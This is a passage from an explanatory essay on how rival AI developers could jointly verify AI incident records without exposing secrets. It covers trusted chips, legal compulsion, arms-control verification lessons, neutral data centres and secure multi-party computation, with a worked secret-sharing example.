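A government might get the data without attacking the chip. The Ritual engineer warns that it could secretly compel the operator to capture data around the protected area, and perhaps compel the maker to hand over keys. The post's example, the US national security letter, is weak because such letters cover only limited records such as subscriber and billing details, but other legal orders go further. American and Chinese developers would have good reason to refuse a custodian that ran on the other country's chips in that country's data centre.

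### Weaknesses that two members know about

Attestations and encrypted records also depend on cryptography that a rival might be able to break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

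The announcement does not show that any trusted chip is insecure. ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, but without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect it.

It would still be awkward for a custodian, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be two of its most likely members. The other members would know that these two rivals understood weaknesses they had not shared. Designers could avoid much of this problem by using post-quantum encryption for the records from the start, but only the chip maker can change how the chip signs its attestations. A rival might also store encrypted records now and break them later. This risk matters less than it does for warheads, because an incident record probably loses its value much sooner than a weapon design.

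### What writers on AI agreements take from arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was fairly optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to AI. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems that states had widely used, and argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable challenges for AI would be no worse than ones states had already managed. Baker considered the most important preparation to be developing secure ways to inspect AI hardware without revealing its users' secrets.

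That condition is demanding. The successes Baker reviewed came from counting missiles, tracking nuclear material and detecting test explosions, and none relied on an information barrier. His history applies more directly to the choice of which records a custodian examines. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A custodian that examines only the records companies choose to submit would have the same weakness.

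Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect that states will be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers need much less preparation. For AI incidents, a whistleblower could also reveal a record that a company never submitted, which the custodian could not do however much its hardware improved.

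Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most detailed plan for shared hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In one version, the parties would install narrow-purpose devices on a data centre's network connections to produce hashes of the traffic without revealing it. The devices could be much simpler than AI chips, so the parties could inspect them or build them together, perhaps within several months.

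The owner of the data centre would later submit the actual data to a second data centre on neutral ground, which both sides had checked and guarded together. This second data centre would act as an information barrier. Its software would confirm that the data matched the hashes, test it against the agreed rules and release only the result.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, in which hardware with an openly published design is added to AI chips and acts as the trusted third party.

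Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but they acknowledge security problems "with no publicly-known robust solutions". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They are more hopeful about physical inspections, which they think can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

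These plans are for checking whether states follow rules on developing and using AI, but the network devices might also help with incidents. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements used in nuclear verification. A device that both sides had inspected could at least produce evidence, not written by the developer, of what a model sent to the outside world. But Harack and colleagues warn that even complete access to the traffic would not reveal its full meaning, because a data centre could hide information in details that look like noise.

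Another proposal is to let people examine the data. A human assessor would work inside the neutral data centre, read what the owner had agreed to show and send out one bit per judgment, possibly by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. An assessor could understand the narrative in an incident record, which a list of yes-or-no features leaves out. However, nobody can erase an assessor's memory, so assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for AI companies or, in extreme cases, live in isolation. Few people seem likely to agree to that to explain a software failure.

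In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

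Daley thinks AI will intensify this conflict, because software that is better at detecting violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will share less, so its rivals will be less certain that it is complying and will demand more access.

The evidence for this cycle is mostly historical, and the cycle should be weaker for a custodian that answers a short, fixed list of questions. A rival could still combine the answers with news of outages or staff changes to work out which company had an incident. Members would also want to add questions as new kinds of failure appeared, and the companies with the most to hide would have a reason to object.

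### Copies, suppliers and simple chips

Random selection among copies works poorly for advanced chips because, as Harack and colleagues report, nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. Members could take dozens apart and still not be sure that the next one matched them.

Random inspection works better against devices attached to a server, because an inspector who opens the server can look for them. If one of a custodian's 50 servers had been doctored, opening ten at random would find it only 20 per cent of the time, and that one server might be enough to expose everyone's records. A custodian that only compared short records could run on one or two machines, which the members could open at every visit. The members would also have to guard the machines between visits, since an attack can take as little as 15 minutes.

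Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival and a neutral party could supply its own version of a network device, with an alarm if the three produced different hashes. The Ritual engineer points out that this kind of duplication makes the results more reliable but secrets less safe.

Suppose three suppliers each provide a machine that processes all the records, and each machine independently has a five per cent chance of being dishonest. A false answer would go unnoticed only if all three machines were dishonest, which has a chance of about 0.01 per cent. But a single dishonest machine could leak the records, and the chance of having at least one is about 14 per cent, compared with five per cent if only one machine were used. Using three machines therefore gives members more reason to trust the answers they receive as inspectors, but increases the risk that their own records will leak when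 they are hosts.

Simple processors are more promising, at least for small tasks. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can reliably image chips with a single layer and large features. The Princeton researchers' Apple IIe processor, which runs at one megahertz, could compare a 20-feature record with 1,000 others in about a second. The stored records would take up about 3,000 bytes.

The old processor could not read the transcripts those features come from. Even a small language model with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion calculations for each word or part of a word. At a million calculations per second, a generous estimate, the processor would take more than half an hour for each one. The UK's AI Security Institute searched nearly four million messages for incidents it had missed. Processing one word from each would take about 250 years, even if the model fitted into the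 computer's memory.

A simple machine could therefore make the comparison trustworthy, but each company would first have to turn its own transcripts into features, and its rivals would have to trust those features.

### Computing without a shared box

Incident records have one large advantage over warheads because their owners can split them up. A warhead's radiation has to enter a detector before anyone can divide the data, so at least one device receives the whole secret. Companies can instead divide their records among machines that they each own, and the machines can calculate an answer together. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. It began with a puzzle Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

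*Distributed Security* (2026) defines security by comparison with an imaginary trusted party who collects everyone's data and announces only the answer. A method is secure if a dishonest participant could have used just its own data and that answer to simulate everything it saw. This resembles the secrecy condition for zero-knowledge proofs.

One common technique is secret sharing, in which each participant splits its data into random-looking shares. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) explains that a share reveals nothing about the original. Suppose three companies want to know how many of them have seen a certain failure. Each picks three numbers whose sum ends in 01 for yes or 00 for no, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

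| Secret answer | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 37 | 52 | 12 |
| B: 0 | 81 | 5 | 14 |
| C: 1 | 20 | 66 | 15 |
| Last two digits of the column total | 38 | 23 | 41 |

The companies announce only the bottom row. Those numbers add up to 102, which ends in 02, so two companies have seen the failure. A knows it is one of them but cannot tell whether the other is B or C. To find out only whether the count is at least two, the companies would need further steps that work on the shares without revealing the total.

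*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a similar system for security incidents. Its example is a Canadian programme with 106 research and education institutions, which hesitate to share complete network logs. The system lets them keep their logs separate and still detect attacks that hit several institutions. If they have no neutral party to combine the results, one of the participants can do it. AI companies could use the same method to find an outside account or address that several companies' models had contacted. They would be harder to satisfy, though, because they have more reason to deceive one another than the Canadian institutions, which mainly fear the same outside attackers.

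Joint computation avoids much of the dispute over the equipment. Each company uses a machine that it bought and guards itself, so nobody has to certify or authenticate a common box. A recorder in A's machine could still steal A's records, but A must already keep those records on machines it trusts. Using several suppliers now protects secrets as well as results, because a thief would need shares from more than one machine. But a dishonest chipmaker whose chips were in all the machines might be able to collect every share.

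The companies would also need a version designed for rivals. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) distinguishes between participants who follow the rules but try to learn what they can and participants who may break the rules in any way. Protection against rule-breakers usually takes more computing and more messages between the machines. Even then, a participant may be able to get the answer first and quit before the others receive it. If the others treated quitting as an admission of cheating, they could wrongly blame an honest company whose machine had crashed.

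No version of the method can detect whether a company submitted false records or left some out. The method also doesn't limit what the result reveals. In the example, B and C could share their answers, subtract them from the total and discover that A had seen the failure.

Speed is also a limit, because the machines have to exchange data throughout much of the calculation. This is manageable for short records but very slow for a large language model reading millions of messages. Companies that wanted a common system to read their transcripts would probably have to go back to a shared machine, or to a person in a guarded official building.
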